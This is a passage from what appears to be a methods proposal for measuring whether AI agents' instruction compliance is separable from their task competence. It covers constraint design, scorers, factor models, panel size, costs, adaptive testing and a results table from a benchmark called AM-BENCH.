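The rules also have to be compatible, and random combinations seldom are. Vasileva's program rejected about 98% of combinations of 12 constraints because they could not all be satisfied. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence, which are harder to meet all together than two at a time. It reports that conflicts grow with the number of instructions and may explain part of the fall in compliance. However, its conflict count includes every response that breaks at least one rule of a pair, so the count would also rise if models simply broke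 more rules.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) goes further and attributes the decline to interference between instructions, based on three models. Vasileva's weak correlations, from a larger panel and after a compatibility check, suggest simple accumulation instead. Rotating the rules would help settle this, because researchers could compare how often agents follow a rule with and without another specific rule present.

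*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to guarantee that tasks are possible. It starts from a correct solution to each of 200 tool-use tasks and adds constraints consistent with that solution. Graduate students checked the results until two in a row found no problem. ComplexIF instead keeps a task only if a strong model satisfies every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This proves that the task is solvable, but it discards tasks that are too hard for the chosen model, which could favor that model and related ones.

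The harness should record violations without blocking them, so that compliance and competence can be scored separately. CCTU's validator instead rejects tool calls that break certain rules and returns an explanation of the error, so a violation can use up turns and lower the completion score.

Finally, compliance has to vary across agents. Huang and colleagues found almost no violations when the instructions were complete, which leaves little variation to correlate with competence. Benchmark designers should run a pilot and replace any rule that nearly every agent follows or nearly every agent breaks.

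### Several measures in two environments

Because of the one-indicator problem, each construct needs at least three measures. The proposal uses three in each of two environments, the service simulation and the terminal from the invented matrix, for 12 scores in all:

| | Service simulation | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence measures | Bookings, refunds, account problems | Code repair, data processing, system setup |
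| Completion scorer | Program compares the database with the right final state | Hidden tests |
| Compliance measures | Rules on procedure, prohibitions, form of replies | Rules on procedure, prohibitions, form of files |
| Compliance scorer | People read transcripts | Program checks the command log |

If people score compliance in one environment and a program scores it in the other, the scores can't agree just because the same judge model produced both. The choice of scorer can change the results substantially. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model passed 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed 21.3%.

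If paying people to read every transcript is too expensive, a judge model could score the transcripts once people have checked its scores on a sample, provided the same judge scores every agent. When Xu and colleagues scored the same responses with three judges, a model's score shifted by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Agreement on individual rubric items was only moderate, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.64.

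### An analysis plan written in advance

The main result should be the correlation between competence in one environment and compliance in the other, corrected for unreliability. This keeps out the method variance that arises within a single environment. The researcher would then fit three models to the 12 scores:

| Model | What it assumes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | A single ability affects all 12 scores | 24 |
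| Two factors | Competence and compliance are separate but may correlate | 25 |
| Bifactor | A general ability affects all the scores, and competence and compliance each add a specific factor | 36 |

The one-factor model is the two-factor model with the correlation fixed at 1, so they differ by one parameter. Comparing their fit tests whether the correlation is below 1. Because 1 is the highest possible value, the usual significance test isn't quite right. It is better to simulate data from the one-factor model and see how often chance produces as large an improvement in fit.

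With a large panel, the researcher would learn little from rejecting a correlation of exactly 1. The bifactor model also estimates how much of the variation in compliance scores general ability does not explain. The researcher should refit this model with the scores assigned to random groups, as in the leaderboard analysis. All three models need an extra term for each environment if scores from the same environment correlate more than the factors predict.

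The plan should also state in advance which results would count for and against separation. These limits seem reasonable:

- Separation gains support if the 95% interval for the corrected correlation lies entirely below 0.90, and compliance in one environment predicts compliance in the other better than competence does.
- Separation loses support if the whole interval lies above 0.90, or if compliance in one environment clearly predicts compliance in the other no better than competence does.
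- Anything else leaves the question open.

The 0.90 cut-off is a convention, like those for the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the data. A failed scorer check should void the result, whichever conclusion the result supports.

### How many models

Correlations between agents are very uncertain in small panels. The table shows the approximate 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.70, assuming that the models are independent:

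| Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

These intervals come from converting the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting back. With 20 models, the data would be consistent with anything from a weak to a very strong relationship.

Correcting for unreliability widens the intervals. If both scores have a reliability of 0.90, the interval for 60 models becomes about 0.60 to 0.90, so its upper end only just reaches the limit. Showing that competence and compliance are practically the same is even harder. If the corrected correlation were 0.97, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.88 with 60 models and 0.91 with 100, so only the 100-model panel would provide evidence against separating them.

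Related models reduce the information further. Suppose the 20 models include four from each of five developers, and the similarity within each group is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. By the rough formula used for the leaderboard's model families, they would provide about as much information as 8 independent models, and the interval around 0.70 would run from about zero to 0.94. The analysis should treat each developer's models as a cluster, and versions of one base model as a cluster even when different developers released them. Bootstrapping would then draw whole clusters instead of individual models.

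Adding developers is therefore more useful than adding versions. A broad panel is feasible, since *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) reports tests of 65 models from 26 organizations. But 60 models from 20 developers might provide only as much information as about 30 independent models. Such a panel could probably establish separation if the true correlation were around 0.6, but not if it were 0.8.

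The cost is manageable. With 60 tasks in each of two environments and four versions of each task, an agent needs 480 runs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, at $350 to $500. At a similar cost per run, testing 60 models in two harnesses would cost roughly $42,000 to $60,000, plus pay for the people who read transcripts.

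For a single agent, 480 runs give fairly precise curves. Each count of constraints has 120 runs, so the standard error of a strict success rate near 50% is about 4.6 points. Compliance is measured with 4,200 rule checks per agent, but checks from the same run aren't independent. Kutomanov cites work showing that related test questions can make the true standard error up to three times the naive one, so the analysis has to cluster by task as well as by developer.

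### What item-level and adaptive methods add

Besides allowing for differences in difficulty, item-level models can leave out rules that an agent never reached and help separate the model from its harness. Ge and colleagues use the formula

P(success) = σ(*θ*(model) + *θ*(harness) − *β*)

where *β* is the task's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. They tested it on combinations of model and harness that it had not seen, although it had seen each part separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. Using each task's average success rate managed 85%.

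The formula has no term for how well a particular model and harness suit each other, though this can affect scores. In Huang's experiments with unclear instructions, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's strict success by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A benchmark can estimate this term by running every model repeatedly in at least two harnesses. The formula would also need separate ability terms for competence and compliance, and a term for whatever affects all the scores from one run.

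More tasks can't make up for too few models. A thousand extra tasks would measure each of 20 models more precisely, but the correlation would still be based on only 20 models. Item-level statistical models also can't show whether a second factor reflects compliance or a quirk of the scorer, as the IFEval results illustrate.

Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the agent's earlier results. Items the agent has about a 50% chance of passing are usually the most informative, because their results are hardest to predict. Krumdick and colleagues predicted models' scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 items. By also accounting for how many tokens each item uses, they cut the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

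Their method would be a poor choice for the study proposed here, because it selects items that help predict performance across many tasks and so favors general factors. If most of those tasks test competence, it could skip nearly all the compliance items. It also starts from the average pattern among earlier models, including how their abilities correlate. After only a few items, an agent's compliance estimate would be inferred partly from its competence, which would make the two look more closely related than they are.

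The validation study should therefore give every agent the full grid. Adaptive testing could be introduced later for routine use, with a minimum number of items for each construct. In Ge and colleagues' coding experiment, adaptive testing's advantage over random selection had mostly disappeared by about 40 tasks anyway.

### A check with known groups

A known-groups check tests whether a score separates groups that should differ on the construct it measures. For compliance, the obvious pair is a base model before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version should follow many more rules, while its ability to do the tasks should change much less.

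Instruction tuning can also improve task scores, which complicates the comparison. According to Kutomanov's review, FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 kinds of task when neither received examples. Some of that advantage may come from understanding the prompt better. To reduce this effect, both versions should see the same worked examples before the tasks without constraints. They should also use the same prompt format, given how much chat templates seem to affect IFEval scores.

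A base model may be unable to produce a valid tool call, so both scores would be near zero. Short tasks with simple tools would help. Another option is to give two copies of the base model the same light training in tool use and then train only one to follow instructions.

Suppose tuning raises compliance on easy tasks from 35% to 85%, and completion without constraints from 50% to 55%. The compliance score would have changed with the training that should change it, while the competence score stayed fairly stable. If both rose by 40 points, either the scores would be mixing the two constructs or the tuning would have taught both. The researcher could investigate by training another copy of the model only on coding, which should mainly raise completion in the terminal.

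Passing this check would support the scores but would not show whether instruction compliance and task competence vary separately among finished agents. Nearly all commercial agents have had instruction tuning, so a difference between tuned and untuned models is weak evidence of how those agents differ from one another.

### What the results table should report

For each combination of model and harness, the benchmark should publish a table showing the completion rate without constraints, the compliance rate for each rule on easy tasks, how much completion falls with each added constraint, and the strict success rate at each number of constraints. Each figure needs an uncertainty interval. The results from AM-BENCH, by Huang and colleagues, show part of such a table. The strict success column averages the rates for the four harnesses.

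| Model | Strict success, full instructions | Lowest and highest harness | Passed all three runs, full instructions | Passed all three runs, ambiguous constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 83% and 85% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 72% and 88% | 76% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 74% and 89% | 69% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 54% and 82% | 56% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 35% and 81% | 52% | 20% |

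Nearly every run was compliant when agents had full instructions, so the first three columns mostly reflect competence. The last column depends much more on how agents treat rules, although judging what an ambiguous rule covers also takes some skill. GLM-5.3 moves from fourth to first in that column, and DeepSeek V4 Flash drops from third to last. Five models are far too few to establish a pattern, and with only 48 tasks, each figure is uncertain by several points.

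The choice of harness could easily change the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 81% of its fully specified runs in NanoBot, level with DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 and two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenClaw it passed 35% and came last, 18 points behind the next model.
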